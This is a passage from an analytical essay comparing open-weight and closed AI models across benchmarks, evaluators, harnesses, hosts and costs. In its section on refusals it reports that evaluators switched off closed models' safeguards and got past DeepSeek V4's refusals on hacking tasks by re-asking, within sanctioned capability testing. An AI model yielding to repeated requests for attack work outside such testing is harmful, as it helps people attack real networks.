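| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | No | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
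| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Public | No | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Public | No | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Public | No | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

These results put V4 level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI read the results in DeepSeek's launch table as putting V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but DeepSeek itself estimated the gap at three to six months, and only for reasoning.

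The table supports the view less clearly than the headline does. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks (FrontierScience and the three mathematics contests), and DeepSeek had not advertised results on any of them. If V4 were good only at the tests in its launch table, it should have done badly on these four. A defender of the view can answer that the four tests are public and of a very familiar kind, so preparing for other science and mathematics tests would also help with these.

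Most of the eight-month gap comes from three tests. V4 trails GPT-5.5 by 39 points on hacking, 34 on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2, and by no more than seven on any other test. V4's good scores on the saturated mathematics tests barely raise its overall rating. It is 199 points below Opus 4.6 on CAISI's scale, so Opus has about three times its odds of solving a given task. One of the three tests, the hacking test, has public questions, and V4's score on it is an estimate because CAISI ran only some of the 285 challenges on V4 and used IRT to fill in the rest.

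CAISI also published a chart that sets DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside some of CAISI's own. Committing to a suite in advance protects the eight-month figure from cherry-picking, but not this chart, whose caption describes CAISI's half as benchmarks "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models".

### The public and the private software test

CAISI's two software benchmarks come closest to a direct comparison of a public test with a private one. On the public SWE-bench Verified, V4 scores 74% and GPT-5.5 scores 81%. On the private PortBench, they score 44% and 78%. GPT-5.5's odds of success are 1.5 times V4's on the public test and 4.5 times V4's on the private one. The gaps in log-odds, which are the natural logarithms of these ratios, are 0.4 and 1.5, respectively.

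Noise is unlikely to explain the difference between the two gaps, which is more than three times its standard error. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 gives standard errors for these scores, which imply standard errors of roughly 0.2 for the smaller gap and 0.3 for the larger.

Preparation could explain the whole difference between the public and private gaps, but that is a lot to assume, because the two tests differ in much more than secrecy. If the gap on SWE-bench Verified were 1.5, as it is on the private test, V4 would have scored about 49% there. DeepSeek's preparation would therefore have had to add 25 points to V4's score, beyond whatever OpenAI's preparation added to GPT-5.5's.

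SWE-bench Verified consists of 489 problems from 12 popular code repositories, such as the web framework Django. The model receives the existing code and a description of a problem, which it has to fix. In PortBench, the model receives a working command-line program and has to rebuild it in another programming language, which usually means writing far more new code and keeping track of it for longer. SWE-bench Verified counts solved problems, while PortBench scores the percentage of hidden test cases that the new program passes, so an unfinished program can earn partial credit. A log-odds gap of 1.5 in test cases passed is therefore not quite equivalent to the same gap in problems solved. CAISI also allowed twice as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) on PortBench. PortBench is also harder. All the models CAISI tested scored lower on it, though GPT-5.5 only slightly.

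Results for other models help show how much of the contrast is specific to DeepSeek. The last two columns give each model's lead over GPT-5.5 in log-odds, with negative values where it trails.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Lead on SWE-bench Verified | Lead on PortBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% | 0.5 | −0.8 |
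| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% | −0.3 | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | −0.5 | −1.6 |

Every model in the table does worse relative to GPT-5.5 on the private test than on the public one. V4 drops by 1.1 units of log-odds, and OpenAI's own small model, GPT-5.4 mini, drops slightly more. Opus 4.8 drops by 1.3, going from clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 to clearly behind it, even though Anthropic is not a trailing developer. The simplest explanation is that GPT-5.5 is unusually good at porting programs. Anthropic may instead have tuned its models heavily for SWE-bench Verified, but that would mean trailing developers are not the only ones that do this.

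The contrast between the two tests therefore depends heavily on choosing GPT-5.5 as the comparison. V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 0.3 on the public test and 0.6 on the private one, and the difference between those gaps could easily be noise. PortBench is good evidence that V4 was well short of GPT-5.5 at one demanding kind of programming, but weak evidence that DeepSeek inflated its public scores more than its rivals did.

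DeepSeek and CAISI disagree even when they use the same public problems. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek measured V4 at 80.6% and CAISI measured it at 74%. DeepSeek ran the test in its own harness with up to 500 steps, while CAISI used a standard harness with a fixed token budget. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of such differences. However, Opus 4.6 scored only about two points lower in CAISI's table than in DeepSeek's.

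### Whether CAISI is a fair judge

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and its mandate includes assessing the AI systems of what the government calls adversaries. The announcement of its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying "American AI dominates". In a discussion of the V4 result on the forum Hacker News, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* (2026), one commenter leaned toward thinking that DeepSeek had tuned V4 for public benchmarks, but also raised a less charitable reading, in which American models win the tests that only the American government can run. An evaluator could favor a model without falsifying anything, simply by looking harder for bugs when that model did badly. The commenter thought a Chinese-led evaluation might well reach the opposite conclusion.

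DeepSeek's paper contains a small example of that. The company wrote 30 professional tasks in Chinese, from fields such as finance and law, and had people compare the results without knowing which model produced them. V4 won or tied 63% of the comparisons with Opus 4.6. Outsiders can't rerun this test either, and its subject suits a Chinese developer about as well as CAISI's tests suit American ones.

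CAISI ran V4 on servers it controlled, with the settings DeepSeek recommended. To check the installation, it ran GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and got 90.4%, close to DeepSeek's published 90.1%. This rules out a badly broken set-up, but it is weaker evidence for long agent tasks such as PortBench, because a fault in the handling of tools might not show up on multiple-choice questions. According to a commenter on Ihle's study, CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores for the American models are lower than the official ones, at 63% against about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 79% against 85% for GPT-5.5. CAISI averages the tasks differently, which evidently did not favor the American models.

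Britain's AI Security Institute provides a partial cross-check. Import AI reports that V4 fell between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the institute's 70 narrow hacking tests. That puts V4 five to eight and a half months behind, with CAISI's figure near the top of that range. The two institutes work together and the British tests cover only one subject, but the result makes it harder to dismiss CAISI's figure as an invention. CAISI's later work also doesn't suggest an agency determined to find a large lead, since in July it put GLM-5.2 only six months behind.

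None of this lets an outsider check the PortBench scores. In May CAISI promised an in-depth description of the test, which would help people judge what PortBench measures. But verifying the scores would require an independent evaluator with access to the tasks, preferably one that neither government employs.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The case of GLM-5.2 is similar to V4's in several respects. Its developer, Z.ai, placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private benchmark. GLM-5.2 came out about eight weeks after V4 and beat it on six of the seven public benchmarks in CAISI's suite, yet scored two points lower on PortBench. The view predicts this pattern of progress on public tests but not on the private one. But most of these differences are small enough to be chance, and a two-point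 difference on PortBench is well within its margin of error.

The next case was Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on July 16, 2026. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates of a 6-to-12-month lead. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

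scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, objected to the choice of tests. Two-thirds of the 35 covered vision or agent work. None tested long documents or hacking, and scaling01 saw no serious mathematics among them. K3 had been only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis' index. On Epoch's index, as scaling01 estimated it from the first available scores, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. On FrontierMath, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months old. Days later the joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment found K3 "significantly below" the newest frontier models at hacking, which was one of the subjects missing from Moonshot's list.

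K3's early score on Epoch's index was rough, though, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. The top of that range matches GPT-5.5, which was less than three months old at the time. Both indexes also mix public and private tests, so the K3 results don't really show a contrast between the two. They are better evidence that a developer's own choice of benchmarks can make it look closer to the leaders than a broader set would.

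### Seventeen benchmarks and a clock

All of these cases concern single models. Ihle's study tracks open-weight models since 2023 across 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public. It sets a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points starting at 5%, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching a threshold and the first open-weight model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds when it came out on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek-R1 passed some of the same ones on January 20, 2025, so the study recorded a lag of 4.3 months for each of those.

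Ihle dates every data point by the release of the open-weight model. Scores that open-weight models haven't yet matched therefore don't affect the estimate for today, which Ihle can compare fairly with earlier periods. About 110 crossings gave a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Kimchi (2026), a software vendor's blog, called this "the cleanest data on this question".

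The data is probably the best of its kind, but it depends on a good deal of judgment. The method works perfectly only if every important model has been tested on every benchmark, and few benchmarks come close to that. If the open-weight model that would have passed 40% first was never tested, the lag is measured to a later model and comes out too long. If the missing model is a closed one, the lag is measured from too late a date and comes out too short. For every threshold, someone had to decide whether the first models on record were plausibly the true first ones.

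Ihle had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, decide which thresholds to accept and write a justification for each decision. The rule was to reject a threshold if a major model was missing and would probably have changed the lag significantly. When the same two models were the first to pass several thresholds on one benchmark, only one of the crossings counted. Ihle then reviewed the decisions by hand and overruled Opus in several cases, always to accept a data point that Opus had been too cautious about. These corrections added data with weaker guarantees, but that needn't bias the lag in either direction, since missing open models and missing closed ones have opposite effects. Using a closed developer's model to make these decisions is a possible conflict of interest, but the data, code and justifications are public, so anyone who distrusts the decisions can apply a stricter rule.

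The clocks also measure something slightly different from the lags in the previous section. Kimi K2.5 produced a ten-month data point on ARC-AGI-2, even though its score was less than ten months behind the frontier, because it stopped a clock that had been running for ten months. A model that clears several thresholds at once contributes the long waits for the lower ones as well as the shorter waits for the higher ones. This tends to lengthen the figures on both private and public tests, so comparing the two is more informative than either number alone.

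An earlier post, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025), measured time lags in the same way on a single private benchmark, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. DeepSeek-R1 took 4.3 months to pass some of o1-preview's thresholds elsewhere, but no open-weight model had caught up with o1-preview on WeirdML after 11 months.

### Secrecy or subject matter

The difference between 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones is not strong evidence of unequal inflation, because the two groups cover different material. The public group includes school mathematics and several exams of general or scientific knowledge. The private group includes research-level mathematics, abstract puzzles, trick questions, long stories and METR's long software tasks. When Ihle sorted the benchmarks by subject, "reasoning" had a clearly longer lag than the other categories,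 and all three reasoning benchmarks were private. Ihle suspects that privacy matters more than subject here, but thinks there is too little data to say much about the categories. If open-weight models are worse at unfamiliar puzzles, the private lag would be long even if the questions were public.

Public tests can produce very large gaps too. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on the SMT mathematics contest, slightly above GPT-5's 92%. On Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, it scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74%. Both sets of questions were publicly available, so secrecy can't explain why GPT-5 had a large lead on only one of them. V4's results are similar, with excellent mathematics scores and a very large deficit on public hacking challenges. Trailing developers may be weakest at long tasks that require tools, and private benchmarks may contain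 more of those tasks.

Some private tests may also favor closed models for reasons unrelated to ability. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. On ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, closed models receive the questions through their own developers' servers, while open-weight models usually run on other companies' machines. If either kind of exposure raised the closed models' scores, they reached those scores earlier than their ability alone would have allowed, and the measured lag on private tests is too long. Outside hosts can also run open-weight models badly, which would lower those models' scores and overstate the lag too.

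The private benchmarks also have gaps in coverage. According to a reader of the study, METR had not evaluated a Chinese model since November 2025, and the last one tested on ARC-AGI-2 was Kimi K2.5, from January 2026. Ihle had expected V4 to shorten the lag more than it had so far, and accepted that new scores could still change the result. If V4 had an official ARC-AGI-2 score of around 40%, it would add some data points with a lag of about five months and others with a lag of eight or nine.

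Ihle argues that the gap in real work is probably larger than even private benchmarks suggest. If trailing developers prepare for public tests, they have probably also prepared, to a lesser extent, for the kinds of task that private tests contain. Ihle labels this argument as speculation.

The private and public lags differed in size but moved together. Both were shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and have grown since, although the two groups have no benchmark in common. If trailing developers had increasingly inflated their public scores, the public lag should have shrunk, or at least grown more slowly than the private one. Ihle thinks the agreement suggests, but does not prove, that the growth is real and that public benchmarks are still informative, even if they understate the gap by almost half. The growth may not extend to every skill, however. On the British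 institute's hacking tests, the lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and fell to between 4 and 7 months for the 2026 models.

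## The view that tests make trailing developers look further behind than they are

In the 17-benchmark comparison above, open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. That difference could have arisen because trailing developers prepared for the public tests or because evaluators ran open-weight models badly on the private ones.

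People who hold this view argue that outside evaluators know the leading American models best and therefore write prompts and tools that suit those models. They add that evaluators rent a trailing developer's model from whichever hosting company is convenient and publish its score without its price. So the trailing model may be better than its independent scores suggest, and may compare better still when price is considered.

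Moonshot AI makes part of this argument itself in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which warns that trust in open-source AI will collapse if users can't tell a model's own defects from "engineering implementation deviations". Moonshot has an obvious interest in blaming implementation rather than its models, but the problems are real, and other researchers have measured several of them. As with inflation, these problems distort the gap only if they lower one model's score more than the other's.

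### Harnesses that suit one model better than another

The harness determines how a model must phrase its commands, what output it receives when a command fails, and when the run ends. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran two closed models (Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra) and three open-weight ones (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) in the same four harnesses. They accessed every model through its own developer's service, so outside hosting companies did not affect the results.

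Kimi K3 often asked to edit a file without supplying the new content. No harness can carry out such a request, so the model gets an error. OpenHands, one of the four harnesses, ends the run if the model keeps repeating the mistake, and it ended 48 of Kimi's runs this way. On one Terminal-Bench 4 task, Kimi had finished designing its solution when it sent the same malformed edit four times, and OpenHands stopped it before it had written any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses.

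The choice of harness can change a comparison a great deal. On ALE-CLI, a set of 99 professional tasks, Kimi K3 was 15 points behind GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands but only 2 points behind in another harness, openJiuwen. The malformed commands Kimi produces in OpenHands are still a weakness of the model, and anyone who uses it there will run into them. But an evaluator who tested only in OpenHands would have a poor idea of what Kimi can do in other harnesses.

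Harnesses can lower leading models' scores just as much. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 scored 57% in OpenHands but 30% in PI, a very simple harness, while GPT-6 Astra scored 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. For a more direct test of the view, the table uses results from Li and colleagues to show the better closed model's lead over the best open-weight model in each harness, in percentage points. The last column uses each model's best score in any harness, including the closed developers' own.

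| Benchmark | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Best harness for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench (general terminal use) | 2.4 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| ALE-CLI | 2.2 | 2.9 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (63 tasks) | 15.9 | 9.5 | 28.6 | 12.7 | 17.5 |

A closed model comes first every time, but the size of its lead varies by a factor of three or more. The gaps in the last column are close to the average of the other four columns, whereas they should be the smallest if shared harnesses mainly held back the trailing developers. However, the closed models had an extra harness to choose from, and Li and colleagues did not try Moonshot's or Z.ai's own. DeepSeek's own harness did little to help V4 Pro, giving it its lowest score of the four on two benchmarks and its highest on the third.

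Other studies find smaller effects. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, note that most harness comparisons rely on single runs, so they also reran models with nothing changed. On 45 difficult software problems, a rerun changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 problems, eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses were within 5 points. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found that scores varied across three harnesses by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but by 7.5 for Thinking Machines' Inkling, a weaker open-weight model.

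The kind of test probably explains much of the disagreement. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solve about 96% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro V2, which leaves little room for any harness to make a difference. Terminal-Bench 4 leaves more room, but each score comes from one run on 63 tasks and has a standard error of about 6 points, so part of the variation in the table is noise. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that agreement between harnesses' rankings of the same models ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on a test of reproducing research results.

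*Doc2Harness* (2026) cites the largest published figures, from a study in which the choice of harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. According to Liu and Han, one harness in that study scored 19% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73% with a full one. Much of the spread between harnesses may therefore reflect how well the researchers connected each one to the benchmark.

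Some evidence suggests that harnesses matter more for weaker models, as this view requires. Epoch AI's *Why Benchmarking Is Hard* reports that changing the harness moved GPT-5 by up to 11% on SWE-bench Verified and Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that scores across harnesses ranged from 34% to 54% for the old Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73% to 78% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. But leading models also lose points in a harness their developer didn't build. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 46% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55% in Anthropic's Claude Code.

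A good harness probably can't turn a clearly weaker model into the leader. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) suggests this is one reason rankings stay fairly stable when harnesses change. A gap of only a few points is much more likely to be overturned by a change of harness.

### Token limits and reasoning settings

Many harnesses and hosts limit the length of a single response. A model that reasons at length can reach the limit before it gives a command or an answer. Claude Code then prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode, a popular open-source alternative, doesn't. When Liu and Han tested Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, 34 of its attempts in OpenCode ended at the limit, and 33 of those failed. The model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. With a higher limit on the affected tasks, it succeeded in 99 of 146 attempts, up from 86. This suggests that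 the limit lowered its score, but the difference could be chance.

Evaluators also limit the total tokens for a task, which penalizes models that need more text to reach the same result. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined the effect of this limit on hacking tests. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the shorter tasks. When it allowed 50 million tokens on a larger set of tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the same closed models as before. A tight token limit therefore doesn't explain the lag on those tasks.

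Wrong settings can also distort a model's scores. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, users reported strange benchmark scores, and the company traced a significant portion of them to incorrect settings for randomness. Moonshot's service now enforces the right values and checks that the harness passes the model's earlier reasoning back to it. Epoch AI found a similar fault with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on the hosting service Amazon Bedrock. The reasoning effort setting didn't arrive correctly when sent through the intermediary OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

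A model's score can also depend on the interface used to test it. Most evaluators can reach any model through a standard interface that OpenAI introduced and other companies copied. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, through MiniMax's own interface. OpenAI reports a gain of at most 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface. Both figures are self-reported and come from different tests, but they suggest that using the standard interface for every model can lower a trailing developer's score much more than a leader's.

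### What outside hosts do to an open-weight model

Any company can host an open-weight model, and hosts differ in their software, hardware and limits. Some also store the model's parameters at lower numerical precision to save memory. *Forty Questions* (2026), an audit of hosts on OpenRouter, found that hosts declared precisions from 16 bits down to 4 and that prices for one model differed up to thirtyfold.

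Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts and kept everything else the same. According to The Decoder, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% at two hosts and below 40% at two others. This gap overstates the effect on published scores, because Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment but normally retries them until they work. Some hosts also cut answers off at a lower limit than they advertised or returned empty responses. These faults are harder to notice than failed requests because the evaluator may record them as ordinary mistakes. Hosts also served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the older Qwen3. Since evaluators want to test a model as soon as it comes out, they often test it when hosting is least reliable.

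Moonshot AI has published the most detailed measurements. For its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, it sent 4,000 requests to each host and checked whether the model used a tool on the requests where it had used one on Moonshot's own service, and whether the tool call had the required format. The table gives the percentage of tool calls in the correct format in November 2025 for two versions of the model.

| Host or serving software | K2 Thinking | K2-0905 |
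|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| AtlasCloud | 96% | 72% |
| vLLM (free serving software) | 87% | 76% |
| DeepInfra | 87% | 100% |
| Together | 85% | 72% |
| Chutes | 83% | 97% |

A host that is reliable for one version can be poor for the next, so evaluators have to check hosts again for every model. The host Nebius produced only half as many tool calls for K2-0905 as Moonshot did. Small error rates also add up in long tasks. If 85% of calls are correct, the chance of 20 correct calls in a row is about 4%. The effect on scores is usually much smaller, because harnesses normally let a model try again after an error. But a model that keeps repeating its mistake, as Kimi did in OpenHands, can still fail the task.

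Moonshot's 100% partly reflects its service rather than the model. The service automatically renames the labels on earlier tool calls to match K2's format, and Moonshot advises other hosts to add software that forces the output into the required format. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes one engineer's attempt to reproduce Moonshot's results. It recommends using copies of K2 with an updated chat template, the file that lays out a conversation for the model. That file comes with the model, so some of the failures were not the hosts' fault. Moonshot also has a commercial interest in the comparison. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) advertises that the official service gives "a major performance boost".

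### Keeping secret questions from the developer

These faults are most likely to affect private tests. The obvious way to run an open-weight model correctly is through its developer's own service, but that means sending the developer the questions. Epoch AI notes that developers' services often guarantee data security less strongly than other hosts do, so the owner of a private test may prefer another host. Closed models don't offer that choice, so the evaluator uses the developer's own set-up. The evaluator also can't check a private test's score against the developer's published results, since there are none.

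Bad hosting could therefore produce longer lags on private tests than on public ones, even if nobody had inflated a score. It would have to lower scores a lot to explain the whole difference of about four months. The frontier has recently gained about one point a month on Epoch's capabilities index, so four months is about 4 points. That corresponds to roughly 8 percentage points on the private benchmark WeirdML and nearly 20 on ARC-AGI. A careful evaluator would probably notice a loss of 20 points but could easily miss one of 8.

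A safer approach is to host the model privately and first check the installation on public questions, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, CAISI used no tools in that check, and it ran its agent tests in a single generic harness.

SWE-bench Verified gives a rough estimate of how much those conditions hurt V4. CAISI's scores were lower than those in DeepSeek's table by 6.6 points for V4 and about two points for Opus 4.6, so V4's score fell by about 0.27 more in log-odds. Adding that back would raise V4's score on the private PortBench from 44% to about 51%, still far below GPT-5.5's 78%. The same correction would add about 50 points on CAISI's overall scale. The frontier took six months to rise the 200 points from V4's level to that of Opus 4.6, so the correction would shorten CAISI's estimated lag from eight months to about six and a half. The true handicap could be larger on longer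 tasks, but it would have to be several times larger for V4 to match Opus 4.6.

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it thinks its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" their maximum capability. This is a judgment by the people who ran the tests rather than a measurement, and it supports only a mild form of the view. AISI also did not use the developers' own services for these models, and it did not estimate whether that affected their scores.

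### Refusals and safeguards

Developers of closed models often block requests that look dangerous, which can lower a model's score on a hacking test without changing its underlying ability. For their joint test of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI had the American models' system-level safeguards switched off, though the public versions have them on. Kimi's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. In its own tests, UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

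Switching the safeguards off is reasonable for measuring which developer has built the more capable model, but the closed models' scores then describe systems that ordinary customers can't use. Someone choosing between a public closed model and a downloadable one for security work may face a much smaller gap, or none. Kimi's hosting arrangements also restricted which evaluations the two institutes could run in the joint test.

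Refusals can affect scores on ordinary software tests too. Gradient's *Hidden Capabilities Revealed* (2026), a post by an investment firm with an interest in open-weight developers, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 84.6% on Terminal-Bench when the tester Vals AI ran it with a server-side fallback for refused requests. If tasks that needed the fallback count as failures, the score is 81.3%. Kimi K3 scored 80.9% in the same fixed harness, so Anthropic's lead shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.4. Moonshot reported 88.3% for K3 in a harness it built for its own models.

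### What the same money buys

Under the same token limit, some models cost far more to run than others. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. People who think evaluators treat trailing developers unfairly would rather compare models at the same price.

The saving depends heavily on the closed model in the comparison. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI found that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4 at $0.28. V4's saving was much smaller against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model CAISI found with similar ability and token prices. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

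Both institutes compared costs only on tasks that both models solved. This makes the weaker model look cheaper than it is, because it fails more often and failed runs tend to cost more. Dan and colleagues found that the median failed run used 1.6 to 2 times as many output tokens as the median successful one. The choice of harness can also affect cost as much as the choice of model. In Liu and Han's tests, the cost of running GLM-5.3-Flash varied by a factor of three to four between harnesses, which is more than GLM-5.2's cost advantage over Opus 4.6.

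Prices are also easier to compare when the models are equally good. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Whether that is a good deal depends on what the customer does about the 35% of tasks that Ergo fails.

### Trying again

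Ten attempts by Ergo cost about as much as one by Opus 5.5. If a reliable check can pick out a correct answer, Ergo needs to succeed only once. How much the extra attempts help depends on why Ergo fails. The table shows three hypothetical patterns of failure that would each give it a first-attempt score of 65%.

| Ergo's chances of solving a task | One attempt | Two attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
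| 65% on every task | 65% | 88% | almost 100% |
| Certain on half the tasks, 50% on another 30%, none on the rest | 65% | 73% | 80% |
| Certain on 65% of tasks, none on the rest | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In the first row, Ergo overtakes Opus with its second attempt, at a fifth of the cost. In the other two it never does.

Liu and Han's reruns suggest that real models are not close to the first row. On their 45 hard problems, 13% of outcomes changed between identical runs. About half of those changes would be from failure to success, so a second attempt adds six or seven points. Each further attempt adds less, because the tasks still unsolved are the harder ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved about 53% of these problems and Opus 5.5 about 82%, while DeepSeek's model cost roughly an eighth as much per task. Closing the 29-point gap would take at least five extra attempts and probably many more, and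 the price difference would cover about seven.

Success is easy to recognize in hacking. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, Kimi would have a 61% chance of succeeding at least once in nine attempts. But the 10% estimate is very uncertain because it comes from only ten attempts, and the simulation has no defenders. On a real network, a failed attempt might raise an alarm and cause the next one to fail.

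Retrying helps much less when the check is imperfect. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluator METR recruited four maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written code. They would have rejected many changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. Suppose 30% of a cheap model's attempts are good, another 30% pass the tests but are unacceptable, and the rest fail. A customer who retries until the tests pass will get good code half the time, however many attempts the budget allows. A stronger model whose attempts are good 60% of the time would do better with a single attempt.

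Without an automatic check, a person has to review every attempt. If an engineer costs $60 an hour and needs 15 minutes per review, each extra attempt costs $15 in labor. That is more than the $12.22 per task that AISI's figures imply a customer would save by choosing V4 over Opus 4.5.

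## The view that no single distance exists

On a third view, there is no single distance between a trailing developer and the frontier. A developer can be level with the frontier at one kind of work and half a year or more behind at another, and the average of the two lags describes neither. People who think tests understate the gap and people who think tests overstate it both assume that there is one true gap.

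Kimi K3's results show why someone might think no single distance separates AI developers. In the week of its release, scaling01 reported that K3 beat every other model at designing web pages and was level with Claude Fable 5 at writing fast code for graphics chips. But it was well behind the leaders at research mathematics and hacking.

### Skills that trailing developers can buy

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that treating the gap as a single "distance" hides which abilities trailing developers have matched. The argument depends on how companies now train models. Much of the recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This requires environments, which are sets of tasks with the software to do them in and a program that checks the results. According to Lambert, the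 leading American companies pay "astronomical sums" for new environments, and trailing developers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount.

A trailing developer can therefore keep up wherever it can buy or build an environment that resembles the test. This works well for coding because developers can make tasks from the large amount of public code. Lambert expects them to have more trouble in accounting, law and health care, where the data is more private and the work often depends on specialized software.

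The skills that benchmarks cover also change, by Lambert's estimate every 12 to 18 months. After ChatGPT came out, developers competed on chat, mathematics and simple code. In 2025 they turned to complex coding and simple agent tasks, and the frontier developers are now moving into specialist office work. While this continues, a trailing developer could be close behind on older skills but far behind on newer ones. Its position on an index would depend on the mix of older and newer skills the index included.

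This view differs from the claim that trailing developers inflate their scores. Lambert presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the closed American ones do, but thinks it would be "incredibly naive and incorrect" to explain their position by overfitting alone. Training a model in a good coding environment does make it better at coding, but it is a mistake to assume that the model has improved equally at everything else.

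Lambert offers little evidence for the mechanism. Lambert cites no prices or sales records, and concedes that evidence about abilities in the newer domains is very limited. A single estimate of the gap is also hard to avoid. Three months later, after Kimi K3 came out, *Kimi K3*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, put the gap at perhaps 3 to 5 months, down from a debated 6 to 9. The article also mentions a growing Chinese industry that produces training data. That industry's budgets are far smaller than Anthropic's, but if it keeps growing, Chinese developers will depend less on buying American environments late.

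### A new set of tests for each era

The research firm SemiAnalysis reaches a similar view from the history of benchmarks. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing models from different years on one set of tests is a mistake, because every benchmark belongs to an era. Its creators design it to distinguish between the models of the day, developers raise their scores until it saturates, and then everyone loses interest in it.

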